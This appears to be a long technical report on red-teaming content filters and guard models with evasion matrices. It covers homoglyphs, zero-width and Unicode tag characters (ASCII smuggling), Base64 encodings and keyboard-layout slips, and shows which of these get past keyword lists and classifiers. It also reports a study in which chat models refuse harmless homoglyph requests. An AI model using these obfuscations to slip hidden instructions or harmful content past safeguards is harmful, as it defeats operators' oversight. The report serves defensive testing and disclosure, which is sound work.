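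Truncation doesn't always cause a miss. One of the seven detectors that Li and colleagues tested caught every zero-width text, while another fell from 75 per cent on clean texts to 46 per cent. Their texts were entirely machine-written, so the part left after truncation still contained evidence. When a content filter checks a text, the harmful part may be a single sentence, so its position matters much more.

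The record should therefore include the token count, the token limit and whether the message was truncated. To distinguish truncation from misreading, the tester can place the same variant at the beginning and at the end of a long harmless message. If the classifier catches it only at the beginning, the variant at the end was probably cut off. Normalising the text before counting tokens may then be a better fix than retraining. The messages in the invented example are short, and none is truncated.

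### Counting joint misses

In the separate runs, the keyword list misses 120 of the 400 variants (30 per cent) and the classifier misses 100 (25 per cent). If the two layers failed independently, the classifier would miss a quarter of the variants that the list missed:

400 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 30 joint misses

The matrix contains 72. Because the filter blocks a message when either layer flags it, it catches 328 variants instead of the predicted 370.

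| | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list catches | 252 | 28 | 280 |
| Keyword list misses | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The two layers' miss totals alone would show only that the number of joint misses was between 0 and 100.

The phi coefficient expresses the connection as one number. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Here it is

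φ = (72 × 252 − 48 × 28) / √(120 × 280 × 100 × 300) ≈ 0.53

Multiplying miss rates is nevertheless a common way to make a first estimate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a short program that does this for a chain of safeguards, then explains where the method fails. If an input classifier can't interpret Telugu (a language of southern India) written in another alphabet, the output classifier probably can't either. In that case, multiplying English miss rates underestimates the residual risk for an Indian service.

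Measurements support this. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven safeguards around one model. The phi coefficient was positive in all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75, and more attacks passed the whole stack than multiplying the safeguards' individual miss rates predicted. The problem is older than AI filters, and the same paper cites Knight and Leveson, who measured how the independence assumption failed for several versions of one program.

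The 400 variants also carry less information than 400 unrelated tests would, because they come from only 20 seeds. A single letter missing from the look-alike table could cause a miss on every seed. Li and colleagues, who also had many altered versions of each original text, kept all versions of a text together when dividing their data and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole groups. Evasion matrices need the same treatment, because a confidence interval that treats each row as independent will usually be too narrow.

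### Shared blind spots and unique catches

Breaking the totals down by family shows where the 72 joint misses come from. Each family has 80 variants.

| Variant family | Keyword list misses | Classifier misses | Both miss | Only keyword list catches | Only classifier catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | 20 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Zero-width character | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Combining character | 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
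| Compatibility form | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Encoding | 80 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 120 | 100 | 72 | 28 | 48 |

Encodings account for 64 of the 72 joint misses. The normaliser has no decoder, so the keyword list misses all 80 encoded variants, and the classifier misses most of them too. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates within each family predicts 4 joint misses for homoglyphs, 1 for combining characters and 64 for encodings, a total of 69, which is close to the actual 72. Nearly all of the excess over 30 therefore arises because encodings are hard for both layers.

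Real safeguards show a similar pattern. In the seven-safeguard test, most of the associations disappeared once the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which appears to be the same study or a closely related one, includes two probes that read the same network and were trained on the same examples. They should therefore have been especially likely to fail together. Their phi coefficient was 0.646, the highest in the comparison, but only 0.026 above the null value used as a baseline.

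The joint misses are equally harmful whichever explanation is right, but the repair depends on the explanation. In the example, replacing the classifier with a different design might not help if the new one can't read Base64 either. A decoder in front of both layers would address up to 64 of the 72 joint misses.

The last two columns of the table show what the filter would lose without each layer. Although the classifier has the lower miss rate, the keyword list catches 28 variants that the classifier misses, 12 of them with zero-width characters, because the list receives normalised text. If the classifier also received normalised text, some of these catches might become unnecessary. The operator could test this by adding another column.

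*PerceptFence* gives a real example of a layer that is weak overall but good at catching one kind of item. It compares its filter with Presidio, a tool for finding personal data, and gitleaks, a tool for finding passwords and access keys. Gitleaks neutralised only 17.9 per cent of the test items, but it caught every access key for the chat service Slack. Presidio had a much lower overall rate than PerceptFence but did better on people's names, neutralising 73.3 per cent against 49.2 per cent.

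Unique catches need checking against the benign twins before they count as a contribution. The invented classifier catches 16 encoded variants that the keyword list misses, but it also flags 14 of the 80 harmless encoded messages, so it is probably reacting to the encoding rather than the meaning. An operator could get much the same result by blocking encoded text at random.

Across all 400 benign twins, the keyword list flags 4 and the classifier flags 24. Both flag two of the same messages, so the filter wrongly blocks 26, or 6.5 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* estimates this rate by multiplying the layers' rates of correct passes and subtracting the product from 1, which here gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.94, or 6.9 per cent. Overlap increases joint misses but slightly reduces wrongful blocks.

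The result also depends on the rule that combines the verdicts. If the invented filter required both layers to agree before blocking, it would catch 252 variants instead of 328 and wrongly block 2 harmless messages instead of 26. Salman and colleagues compared three such rules for groups of spam detectors. Flagging a message on a single vote gave the best protection against altered messages but produced more false positives. They suggest choosing the rule by type of traffic, since wrongly blocking a bank code does more harm than wrongly blocking an advertisement.

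### A published coverage table

Few teams publish matrices of their own filters, but Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, include a small one for the input scanner of a payment system for AI agents:

| Change to the text | Detected? | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Greek homoglyphs | Yes | |
| Zero-width characters | Yes | |
| HTML entities, which write characters as numeric codes | Yes | |
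| Full-width Latin letters | Yes | |
| Ordinary prose in six languages other than English | Yes | |
| Text inside a code block | Yes | |
| Text inside HTML or XML comments | Yes | |
| Identifier split across several fields | Partly | Reassemble the fragments |
| Base64 | No | Decode before scanning |
| URL encoding | No | Decode before scanning |

The scanner detects seven kinds of change, partly detects one, and misses two. Both misses are encodings, as in the invented example, and the fix is again to decode the text before scanning it. Louck and colleagues also state that they did not test combinations of encodings. Listing what was not tested is worth copying, because readers could otherwise mistake a missing row for a passed test.

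The table would be too coarse to serve as a baseline run. A "yes" comes without a count, so a later version could miss a third of all homoglyph variants and still get the same entry based on a few examples. "Partly" is even harder to compare between versions. The table also gives one verdict for the whole scanner, so readers can't tell which checks made each detection or how many detections depend on a single check.

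### What open test tools produce

Existing tools can generate some of the variants. One is Promptfoo, an open-source program for testing applications built on language models. According to its *Homoglyph Encoding Strategy* page, a user adds one line to a configuration file, and the program replaces ordinary letters in each test case with look-alikes, then tests whether the model processes the altered text differently. The page lists Base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits and symbols) as related techniques.

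A tester should save the output of such a tool. Promptfoo lists five example replacements, all Cyrillic, but its sample sentences also replace "k" with a Cyrillic "к", so someone who rebuilt the test set from the list alone would get different variants. One homoglyph strategy also supplies only part of a family, so a matrix with four changes per family needs some custom code.

Promptfoo's page covers the behaviour of the AI system as a whole, much as GoTestWAF records a firewall's final decision, and does not describe a layer-by-layer record. An operator can still use Promptfoo for the matrix's rows and write a separate script that sends each saved variant to the normaliser, the keyword list and the classifier. The script needs access to every layer, which an operator usually has for its own filter but may not have for a supplier's.

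### Who may see the failing strings

A finished matrix contains a list of spellings that defeat the filter, and the 72 joint misses would be the most useful part for an attacker. Only the people who repair the filter or rerun the test should have access to the strings. Managers, auditors and other teams can work with row identifiers and rates per family. For example, knowing that the filter misses 64 of 80 encoded variants is enough to decide on a budget for a decoder, and it doesn't reveal which messages get through.

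Strings often leak through routine software. Many test programs print the failing input in a build log that the whole engineering department can read, so the team should set them to print the row identifier instead. Error trackers, screenshots and chat messages create more copies. If testers use an outside company's language model to check whether variants are readable, that company also receives the variants, and the team needs to know how long it stores them.

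The strings should also stay out of the classifier's training data. A classifier trained on row 07-homoglyph-1 may catch that row and still miss every similar one. Salman and colleagues drew the messages they altered for training from their test set, an overlap that a regression test should avoid. The team can make new training variants from other seeds and leave the matrix untouched.

When the gap is in a supplier's product, the operator should first rule out its own mistakes by checking the plain control, repeating the request several times, and confirming that the product is up to date and the threshold is set as intended. It should also check that its contract permits this kind of testing.

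The operator then sends the report to the supplier's security contact, not to a public forum. The report should give the product version, the settings, the time of the request, the code points, and the expected and actual verdicts. If a harmless marker word reproduces the fault, the operator includes only that word as the example. A classifier fault may require real harmful examples. A few are enough, and they should go through an encrypted channel the supplier has agreed to.

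Suppliers may treat a single missed message as an ordinary classification error rather than a security fault. A miss rate for the whole family, with results for the plain controls and benign twins, makes a stronger case. The tester and the supplier should also agree on when either may publish the finding, and in how much detail.

Until a fix arrives, the operator can add its own layer, such as a normaliser or a decoder in front of the supplier's classifier. The operator keeps the reported rows in the matrix and reruns all 840 rows when the supplier announces a fix.

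## Invisible characters in a 2026 email campaign

From February to May 2026, a phishing campaign sent millions of e-mails offering business loans and lines of credit, with an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding". Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe how Microsoft found the campaign and how its e-mail filter, Defender for Office 365, dealt with it. They give real counts for a kind of change that belongs in the zero-width family of an evasion matrix, but they did not test the filter's layers separately.

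### A signature that flagged three flags

The invisible character came from Unicode's Tags block, which runs from U+E0000 to U+E007F and has an invisible counterpart for each printable ASCII character, such as U+E0061 for "a". The block was originally meant to mark the language of a text, a use now largely obsolete. Security researchers took an interest in it because it can hide instructions that people don't see but an AI model can decode, a technique known as ASCII smuggling.

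Microsoft wrote a signature, or search pattern, to find such instructions in e-mail. The first version matched any message containing a tag character, so it kept catching legitimate messages with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales.

Tag characters are part of these three emojis. *Unicode Emoji* (Davis and Holbrook, 2026) defines an emoji tag sequence as a base emoji, then one or more characters from U+E0020 to U+E007E, then the closing character U+E007F. The flag of Wales is a black flag followed by the tag counterparts of "gbwls" and the closing character. A single tag character inside "funding" doesn't fit this definition, because it follows an ordinary letter and has no closing character.

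After Microsoft excluded the three flags, the remaining hits came mostly from e-mail security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages with tag characters.

A list of three flags may be too short for another service. According to Emojipedia's *Emoji Tag Sequence*, WhatsApp also supported a Texas flag of this type as of 2020. Exempting every sequence with the right structure would be too generous, however, because the definition sets no limit on the number of tag characters before the closing one, which leaves room for hidden instructions. The exception should also cover only the flag's own characters, not the whole message. A few rows in the matrix can check this:

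| Test message | Expected result from a tag-character check |
|---|---|
| Flag of Wales | Not flagged |
| "cocoa" with a tag character inside | Flagged |
| Both in one message | Flagged |
| Flag of Texas | Depends on whether the service supports it |

A matrix containing only attacks would not have revealed the problem with the flags. Adding benign twins probably would not have revealed it either, because the flags appear in text that nobody has altered. The harmless rows therefore need to include ordinary uses of each unusual character as well as benign twins.

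### What the counts mean

The signature matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million on 9 February, about 62 times as many. Some of the difference could have been a normal weekly pattern, since 8 February was a Sunday, but Microsoft's chart shows low counts throughout the preceding week. The campaign then ran on weekdays and almost stopped at weekends.

The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80 per cent, and it dropped sharply again after 15 May. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out that Microsoft also gives a peak of over 2.3 million on 11 February. The two dates are compatible because the earlier peak comes from a chart that covers only the week before and the week after the campaign first used tag characters.

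Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing e-mails in the first quarter of 2026, or about 92 million a day. On its busiest day, the campaign amounted to less than 3 per cent of that daily average.

A hit shows only that a message contains certain characters. HotHardware's *Microsoft Exposes Sneaky Unicode Trick Hiding In Millions Of Emails* treats the 5,000 to 20,000 daily hits before 9 February as spam and dates the start of the campaign to about 2 February, but Microsoft describes those earlier hits as mostly benign. Its researchers expected the new messages to contain hidden instructions to AI assistants, but when they read a sample, they found finance words split by invisible characters. About 96 per cent of the flagged messages fitted the campaign's pattern of finance-themed sender domains, and the rest came from unrelated senders.

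### How different layers read "funding"

The campaign used U+E0020, the tag counterpart of a space. The word reached the filter as "fun", the invisible character, and "ding".

After "fun", a literal match needs a "d", finds U+E0020 and fails.

The effect on a tokeniser is harder to predict. The tag character takes four bytes in UTF-8, so "funding" grows from seven bytes to eleven. Microsoft suggests that a tokeniser might return "fun", an unexpected tag character and "ding", or that it might return rare or unknown pieces. Microsoft thinks that misleading the classifier helps an attacker more than defeating a literal match. But it gives no classifier scores for split and unsplit words, so the size of the effect is unknown.

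A normaliser can restore the word before it reaches either of these layers, but only if it deletes tag characters. The four Unicode normalisation forms, including NFKC, do not delete them. A normaliser with its own list of zero-width characters will also fail if the list omits the Tags block. If every zero-width row in the matrix uses U+200B, the filter can pass all of them and still miss this campaign's spelling.

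Text recognition works from an image of the message. Most fonts don't display tag characters, so the software reads "funding", as a person would. Defender can use text recognition, which also works when the hidden characters are ordinary letters. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) describes a July 2021 campaign that broke up keywords with letters in a font of size zero. A Unicode normaliser keeps those letters because they have normal code points, but they don't appear in the image.

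Text recognition also has gaps. Attackers in 2021 also used soft hyphens, which are invisible unless a line breaks at them, so the recognised text may depend on the width of the image. If a message hides instructions entirely in tag characters, the image does not show them, but a language model that receives the original text may still decode them.

Disguised text in spam is much older than this campaign. *Fighting unicode-obfuscated spam* (2007) reported that spammers were increasingly using it to get past filters. By December 2023 Google had upgraded Gmail's spam detection to cope with look-alike letters, according to Ars Technica's *Gmail's AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years* (2023). Microsoft considers the choice of tag characters and the scale to be new in 2026.

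### Normalise before you match

Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match". Before a filter applies keywords, signatures or other text patterns, it should strip or fold any invisible characters in the subject and body. Stripping deletes a character, while folding replaces it with a related ordinary one. For tag characters the two operations give different results:

| Original text | After deleting tag characters | After replacing them with their ASCII counterparts |
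|---|---|---|
| "cocoa" with U+E0020 after "co" | cocoa | co coa |
| "cocoa" written entirely in tag characters | Nothing | cocoa |
| Flag of Wales | Black flag | Black flag and "gbwls" |

Deleting the tag characters rejoins the words this campaign split, but it also removes any word hidden in tag characters before the keyword list can find it. Replacing them with ordinary characters reveals the hidden word but leaves the split word broken, because the tag space becomes an ordinary space. A filter in front of a language model could run the keyword list on both versions of the text. The matrix then needs a row for each kind of variant, since passing one doesn't show that the filter would pass the other.

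Microsoft also recommends normalising text before an AI assistant receives it. Otherwise the filter may pass a cleaned copy while the model receives the original with its hidden instructions. Unlike zero-width joiners and non-joiners, tag characters have few legitimate uses apart from flag emoji, so a service can delete them from the model's input with little harm to legitimate text if it keeps the ones used in flags.

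### What the 99 per cent figure covers

Microsoft says that layers that did not depend on catching the tag characters flagged over 99 per cent of the messages. TNW concludes that the evasion failed. That seems fair for Defender, but the figure comes from Microsoft, which makes the filter, and covers only one campaign. It also can't show how well the text layers handled the altered words.

The layers behind the figure include reputation checks on senders, network addresses, domains and links, along with authentication, brand impersonation checks and machine-learning classifiers. Microsoft doesn't give separate results for each layer. The total could be over 99 per cent even if the classifiers missed most of the messages, provided the reputation checks flagged nearly all of them.

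Much of the evidence was outside the text. The sender delivered the messages through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate e-mail marketing platform. In two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92 per cent of the volume came from a single block of network addresses. Across the measured activity, about 99.8 per cent of messages matched either the platform's sender-address pattern or its tracking links. Legitimate customers' emails have the same features, so Microsoft warns against blocking on them alone, but they are useful in combination with other signs. A filter that receives only the text of a chat message has no sending server to check and often no link, so this case gives its operator no reason to expect a result close to Defender's.

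The remaining messages made up less than 1 per cent, and the tag signature may have caught some of them. On the busiest day, 1 per cent would have been 23,700 messages. The percentage leaves out mail to people who use other filters, and the campaign may have got past those filters more often.

To measure the effect of the tag characters, Microsoft would have needed the same messages from the same senders without the insertions as controls. The campaign offered a rough substitute, because the security company Fortra had documented it in September 2025, before the tag characters appeared, and it continued after they had mostly gone. Comparing the classifier's scores across these phases would have given some indication of the effect, although the sender changed other things too. Without such a comparison, nobody can count the joint misses of the layers that read text.

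### ActiveCampaign's test

Microsoft told ActiveCampaign about its findings before publishing them. ActiveCampaign replied that it had tested the technique on its own moderation systems, and that altered messages "receive the same moderation verdicts as their unobfuscated equivalents". An evasion matrix makes the same comparison between a variant and its plain control.

The statement doesn't include the number of messages, the characters tested or an error rate. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* repeats it without adding any of these. The number matters because a small test can easily miss a difference. If *n* independent pairs all receive matching verdicts, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true share of differing pairs is

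1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 10 pairs the limit is about 26 per cent, and with 300 it is about 1 per cent. For a sender of a million messages a day, 1 per cent is 10,000 messages a day.

Equal verdicts also don't mean that the filter catches anything. Suppose that two invented filters each judge 100 pairs:

| | Blocks both messages | Allows both messages | Gives different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 95 pairs | 5 pairs | 0 pairs |
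| Filter B | 5 pairs | 95 pairs | 0 pairs |

ActiveCampaign's statement would be true of either filter. Its platform delivered a very large number of the campaign's e-mails, so its moderation evidently let many through at the time. The plain versions might have passed too. The company could also have changed its systems between February and the test.

ActiveCampaign also says it treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious in itself. If that suspicion can change a verdict, some altered messages should receive stricter verdicts than their plain versions, so the verdicts would no longer be equal. Both claims can still be true if the suspicion leads to a separate step, such as a review of the customer's account. An operator who runs this kind of test should count the two kinds of mismatch separately. The disguise has worked if the filter catches the plain message but misses the variant.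 If it catches only the variant, it is probably reacting to the unusual characters.

### Rare characters as a warning sign

Microsoft argues that tag characters are so rare in normal e-mail outside flag emoji that their presence is a strong sign of abuse.

A match with the signature is stronger evidence of abuse when more abuse is under way. Before 9 February, most of the messages it matched were harmless, but over the whole measured period about 96 per cent of matches fitted the campaign. Suppose a check flags 20,000 harmless messages every day. All its alarms are false on a day with no attack, but only about 2 per cent are false on a day when it also flags a million phishing emails. The false-positive rate is the same on both days, because the check flags the same share of harmless mail. An operator therefore needs recent traffic counts as well as the matrix to decide what an alarm should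 trigger.

For a precise rule, Microsoft recommends combining the tag characters with the finance-themed sender names and using the delivery pattern as supporting evidence. Its 2021 article describes a similar approach to soft hyphens and other oddities, with rules weighted so that several suspicious techniques together trigger a response. Soft hyphens need this caution more than tag characters do because they are commonly used in formatting.

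The warning check should have its own column in a matrix, and the check has to receive the original text. If the normaliser deletes the tag characters first, the check can't detect them. This fault would appear as a row whose message is caught when the check runs alone but missed when the message goes through the whole filter.

The campaign continued after May with very few tag characters. A filter that relied on those characters to recognise the campaign would have lost that evidence just as the spelling returned to normal. The plain controls therefore have to pass with the warning check switched off.

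## A Russian-language guard model measured change by change

Microsoft's figures for the e-mail campaign cover a single invisible character. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tests the guard model of the same name, a classifier that labels chat messages safe or unsafe, on eight changes to the text. It reports the model's errors on harmful and harmless requests, first as written and then after each change. All three researchers work for HiveTrace, which developed the model. Anyone can download the model, but HiveTrace keeps the test sets and test code private, so outsiders can't repeat these measurements.

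The model has 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which is small for a language model. HiveTrace trained it on 464,092 Russian and English examples, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. For each message the model computes one score for the word "safe", *s*, and one for "unsafe", *u*. The higher score decides the verdict, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s* − *u*))

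No normaliser runs before the model, so it receives every altered spelling unchanged. Arranged as an evasion matrix, the paper's results would have many rows and one column.

### Filled rows and empty rows

The table adds illustrations based on the harmless word "какао", Russian for cocoa. They are not items from HiveTrace's test set.

| Change to the request | Illustration | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Training examples with this change |
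|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all clean requests | какао | 1.6% | 4.1% | |
| None, only the requests that are later altered | какао | 5.3% | 4.1% | |
| All lower case | какао | 3.3% | 4.6% | 0 |
| All capitals | КАКАО | 17.3% | 7.0% | 0 |
| Random capitals | кАкаО | 19.3% | 13.6% | 6,163 |
| Symbols inserted | ка_као | 8.4% | 9.9% | 6,474 |
| Symbols in place of letters | к*као | 12.7% | 12.2% | 6,299 |
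| Latin transliteration | kakao | 13.1% | 8.1% | 3,566 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | rfrfj | 26.2% | 12.5% | 3,548 |
| Informal rewriting | New wording | 10.7% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Zero-width characters inserted | Looks like "какао" | Not tested | Not tested | 6,479 |
| Phonetic spelling | кокао | Not tested | Not tested | 3,410 |
| Leetspeak | к4к40 | Not tested | Not tested | 2,790 |

Each altered row is based on about 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests. The clean set has the same 345 harmful requests but 4,234 harmless ones, so its false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent is not a fair baseline for the other rows. A fairer baseline is 5.3 per cent, the share of the 450 harmless requests that the model flags before HiveTrace alters them. The wrong keyboard layout makes false positives about five times as common as in that baseline, though the increase would look sixteenfold against the 1.6 per cent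 rate.

The wrong-layout change imitates the common mistake of typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, which turns "какао" into "rfrfj". Harmless users make this mistake too, and the model flags about 118 of the 450 harmless requests when they are typed this way.

Informal rewriting has the opposite profile, with about 106 harmful requests missed and fewer false alarms than most other changes. It alters the wording and not only the characters, so unlike capitalization it can remove a request's meaning. Some of the misses may therefore be requests that are no longer clearly harmful.

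Small differences between rows could be due to chance. The keyboard miss rate (43 of 344 requests) has a 95 per cent interval of about 9 to 16 per cent, which includes the rates for random capitals and both symbol changes.

The last three rows are empty because HiveTrace's test doesn't include those changes. Together they account for 12,679 of the 38,729 altered examples in training, almost a third, and one of them, zero-width insertion, has more training examples than any other change. The row for inserted symbols may suggest how the model would do on zero-width insertion, since both changes put extra characters inside words, but it can't replace a test. Salman and colleagues compared a spam classifier trained on messages with inserted characters with one trained on their full range of changes. The first classifier came within 2.3 percentage points of the second on five related changes and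 within 4.0 on reordered text, but fell 19.8 points behind on homoglyphs.

HiveTrace also tested the changes only on requests, although the model can check replies too and its training included altered replies. A matrix with separate columns for requests and replies would therefore have no results for altered text in the reply column.

### What the averages hide

Across all eight changes, the model wrongly flags 13.9 per cent of harmless requests and misses 12.3 per cent of harmful ones. Although the two averages are close, both rates vary by change. The model flags harmless wrong-layout text at nearly twice the average rate and misses harmful informal rewrites at two and a half times the average rate.

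Adding the clean requests lowers the false-positive rate to 7.3 per cent but the miss rate only to 11.4 per cent, because the clean set contributes 4,234 harmless requests and only 345 harmful ones. An operator whose users often forget to switch keyboards would see a false-positive rate far above 7.3 per cent.

A combined score can mislead in a different way. The paper uses F1, a common measure that combines both kinds of error. If *C* is the number of harmful items caught, *F* the number of false alarms and *M* the number of misses, then

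F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *F* + *M*)

For all clean requests, *C* is 331, *F* is 69 and *M* is 14, which gives an F1 of 0.889. Lower-case text scores higher, at 0.955, mostly because its row includes fewer harmless requests. When clean text is limited to the same 450 harmless requests, it has 24 false alarms and its F1 rises to 0.946. Rows with different faults can also have nearly equal F1 scores. Text in all capitals scores 0.863 and text with symbols in place of letters scores 0.860, although the first has more false alarms and the second has more misses.

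The separate rows also suggest adding a normaliser that lower-cases every request before the model receives it. If the script changed nothing but case, lower-casing a request with random capitals produces exactly the text tested in the lower-case row. The normaliser should therefore reduce the miss rate for random capitals from 13.6 to 4.6 per cent, and the false-positive rate from 19.3 to 3.3 per cent. Results for all capitals would improve as well. Clean requests would also get the lower-case results, with about nine fewer false alarms and two more misses on these items. The operator would still need to test the normaliser on ordinary Russian and English traffic, where capitals sometimes carry meaning.

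### Benign twins in practice

HiveTrace pairs each harmful prompt in its Russian development sets with a harmless one from the same field. For example, a prompt about drugs is paired with one about pharmacology, and a prompt promoting fascism with one about the history of fascism. A script then makes the same changes to both, so the pairs work like the positive and negative tests for firewall rules.

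When requests are written in capitals, the model misses only 7.0 per cent of the harmful ones, but it also flags 17.3 per cent of their harmless twins, up from 5.3 per cent. Part of the high catch rate may therefore come from a general tendency to flag capitals, which a test using only harmful requests would not show.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found a more extreme case. They gave four open chat models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain text and in homoglyphs, and counted refusals. Two of the models behaved as follows:

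| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, homoglyphs | Harmless, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |

Under homoglyphs, Llama refused harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, while Qwen still refused harmful ones more often. The study's harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, fell from 82 points to zero for Llama and from 81 to 61 for Qwen. A test with only harmful requests would not show this difference and would rank Llama slightly ahead.

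Much of Llama's change came from the instructions around the text, which told the model that the text was encoded and asked it to work with the encoding. When Zhang and colleagues put unaltered harmless requests inside the same instructions, Llama refused 83 per cent of them. A matrix that puts its variants inside standard instructions therefore needs unaltered controls inside those instructions too.

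These were refusals by chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates are of little use for judging guard models, but the same subtraction works for a guard's flags. For HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the gap is about 91 points on the plain control, 61 with the wrong keyboard layout and 59 after informal rewriting. By this measure, the last two changes reduce performance by similar amounts, even though one mainly causes false alarms and the other mainly causes missed detections.

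Twins are also useful in training. If altered spellings appeared only in harmful examples, a classifier could learn that strange spelling means harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on another open guard, raises the same concern about languages and describes including each language in both safe and unsafe examples. For every harmful subcategory in the guard's policy, its developers also wrote harmless counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent. HiveTrace likewise altered both harmful and harmless training examples, with a ratio of about 0.81 harmful altered requests to each harmless one. The keyboard row shows that this kind of balance doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate.

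Because the twins are harmless requests on sensitive topics, they can exaggerate how often a guard will wrongly flag ordinary users' messages. The model flagged only about 45 (1.2 per cent) of the 3,784 clean harmless requests outside the 450 that HiveTrace altered. An operator needs the twins to compare changes, and a sample of everyday messages to estimate the number of complaints.

### Two versions of one keyboard slip

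An early build of the model missed 67.5 per cent of harmful requests in the wrong layout. Oblakov and colleagues traced the problem to a disagreement between two scripts. Five Russian letters, б, ж, х, ъ and ю, share their keys with punctuation marks on an English keyboard. The script for the training data turned these letters into punctuation, while the script for the test data left them in Cyrillic. The harmless word "хлеб", which means bread, shows the difference:

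| Source of the text | Result for "хлеб" |
|---|---|
| A person typing with the computer set to English | [kt, |
| The test script | хktб |

The test therefore contained spellings that were absent from the early build's training data. HiveTrace changed the training script to match the test script, and the released model misses 12.5 per cent.

Oblakov and colleagues say that this establishes the direction of the change but is not a controlled comparison, because the builds differ in more than the script. HiveTrace had also changed the proportions of altered examples in the training data. A controlled comparison would train two copies of the model on the same data, with only those letters treated differently, and test both copies on both versions of the slip. It would also report false positives, because a build that flags more of everything will miss less even if it hasn't learned to read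 the text.

In an earlier experiment, HiveTrace removed all keyboard examples from training, and the miss rate for this change rose from 35.7 to 62.6 per cent. Those figures come from older builds, so they can't be compared directly with the 67.5 per cent, but they are consistent with the mismatched examples having hardly helped.

The repair made the training data match the test, but a person who makes this slip at a keyboard produces punctuation, as the old training script did. The figure of 12.5 per cent may therefore describe the test script's spelling better than what people type. A matrix for a Russian service should have a row for each version and include some real slips from users who have agreed to share them.

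Sharing one script between training and testing would have prevented the mismatch, but an error in that script would affect both sides equally, and the model would pass a test on spellings that no user produces. With separate scripts, such an error at least shows up as a poor result. Before retraining, the team can compare the two scripts' output on a few harmless words that together use every letter of the alphabet, including "хлеб", which would have revealed this mismatch.

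### Fewer misses, more false alarms

The build just before the release missed 6.1 per cent of harmful requests in the wrong layout and flagged 35.8 per cent of harmless ones. For the release, HiveTrace changed the balance of altered training examples, which reduced false alarms to 26.2 per cent but doubled the misses. F1 for all altered requests rose from 0.849 to 0.852. That gain is too small to count as an improvement, because the results had a standard deviation of 0.011 when the team later trained the same recipe from three random starting points.

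Which version is better depends on the traffic. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages in the wrong layout:

| Invented traffic | Wrongly flagged, earlier build | Wrongly flagged, release | Missed, earlier build | Missed, release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful, 9,000 harmless | 3,222 | 2,358 | 61 | 125 |
| 5,000 harmful, 5,000 harmless | 1,790 | 1,310 | 305 | 625 |

The release avoids 864 wrongful flags but adds 64 misses in the first case, and avoids 480 but adds 320 in the second. The operator has to decide how serious a miss is compared with a wrongful flag, and the answer will differ between a recipe site and a service for children.

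Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. New training data is meant to reduce both. HiveTrace tried six further rounds of added data, and none reduced both error rates on altered text. Three rounds that added difficult harmless replies and closely matched pairs lowered one error rate but raised the other. Averaging the weights of several versions of the model brought no improvement.

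Another round aimed to reduce over-blocking. It cut false positives from 61 to 20 per cent on OR-Bench-hard, a public set of harmless prompts that look risky, and from 26.2 to 22.2 per cent on wrong-layout text. But misses on altered harmful text rose from 9.7 to 11.6 per cent. HiveTrace rejected the round because it had a rule against accepting statistically clear regressions. Some operators would have accepted 1.9 points more misses for such a large drop in false positives. Setting such a rule is a policy decision made in advance, and the people responsible for the service should help make it.

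It is unclear whether a larger model would avoid this trade-off. All the rounds used the same 0.6-billion-parameter model, so, as Oblakov and colleagues point out, it's impossible to tell from them whether the model lacked suitable data or capacity. The team also considered training it on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter model, but size alone evidently doesn't help with the keyboard change. On a sample of keyboard items, the larger model flagged 82.7 per cent of the harmless ones, against 25.3 per cent for the small one.

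The same paper compares fifteen guards on all eight changes together. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the smallest share of harmful requests, 13 per cent, and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 15 per cent but wrongly flagged only 5 per cent. That balance may well suit more services, though Qwen3Guard took about ten times as long per message. HiveTrace had an advantage because it wrote the test and trained its model on five of the eight changes. The comparison isn't broken down by change, so it's unclear whether Qwen3Guard also does badly on the keyboard slip.

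### The set kept back until release

HiveTrace used three of its test sets to decide which versions of the model to keep, and did not record how often it consulted each one. Oblakov and colleagues therefore warn that results on those sets, one of which produced the per-change table, may be optimistic. The team reserved a fourth set before development began, ran the finished model on it once, and made no changes afterwards.

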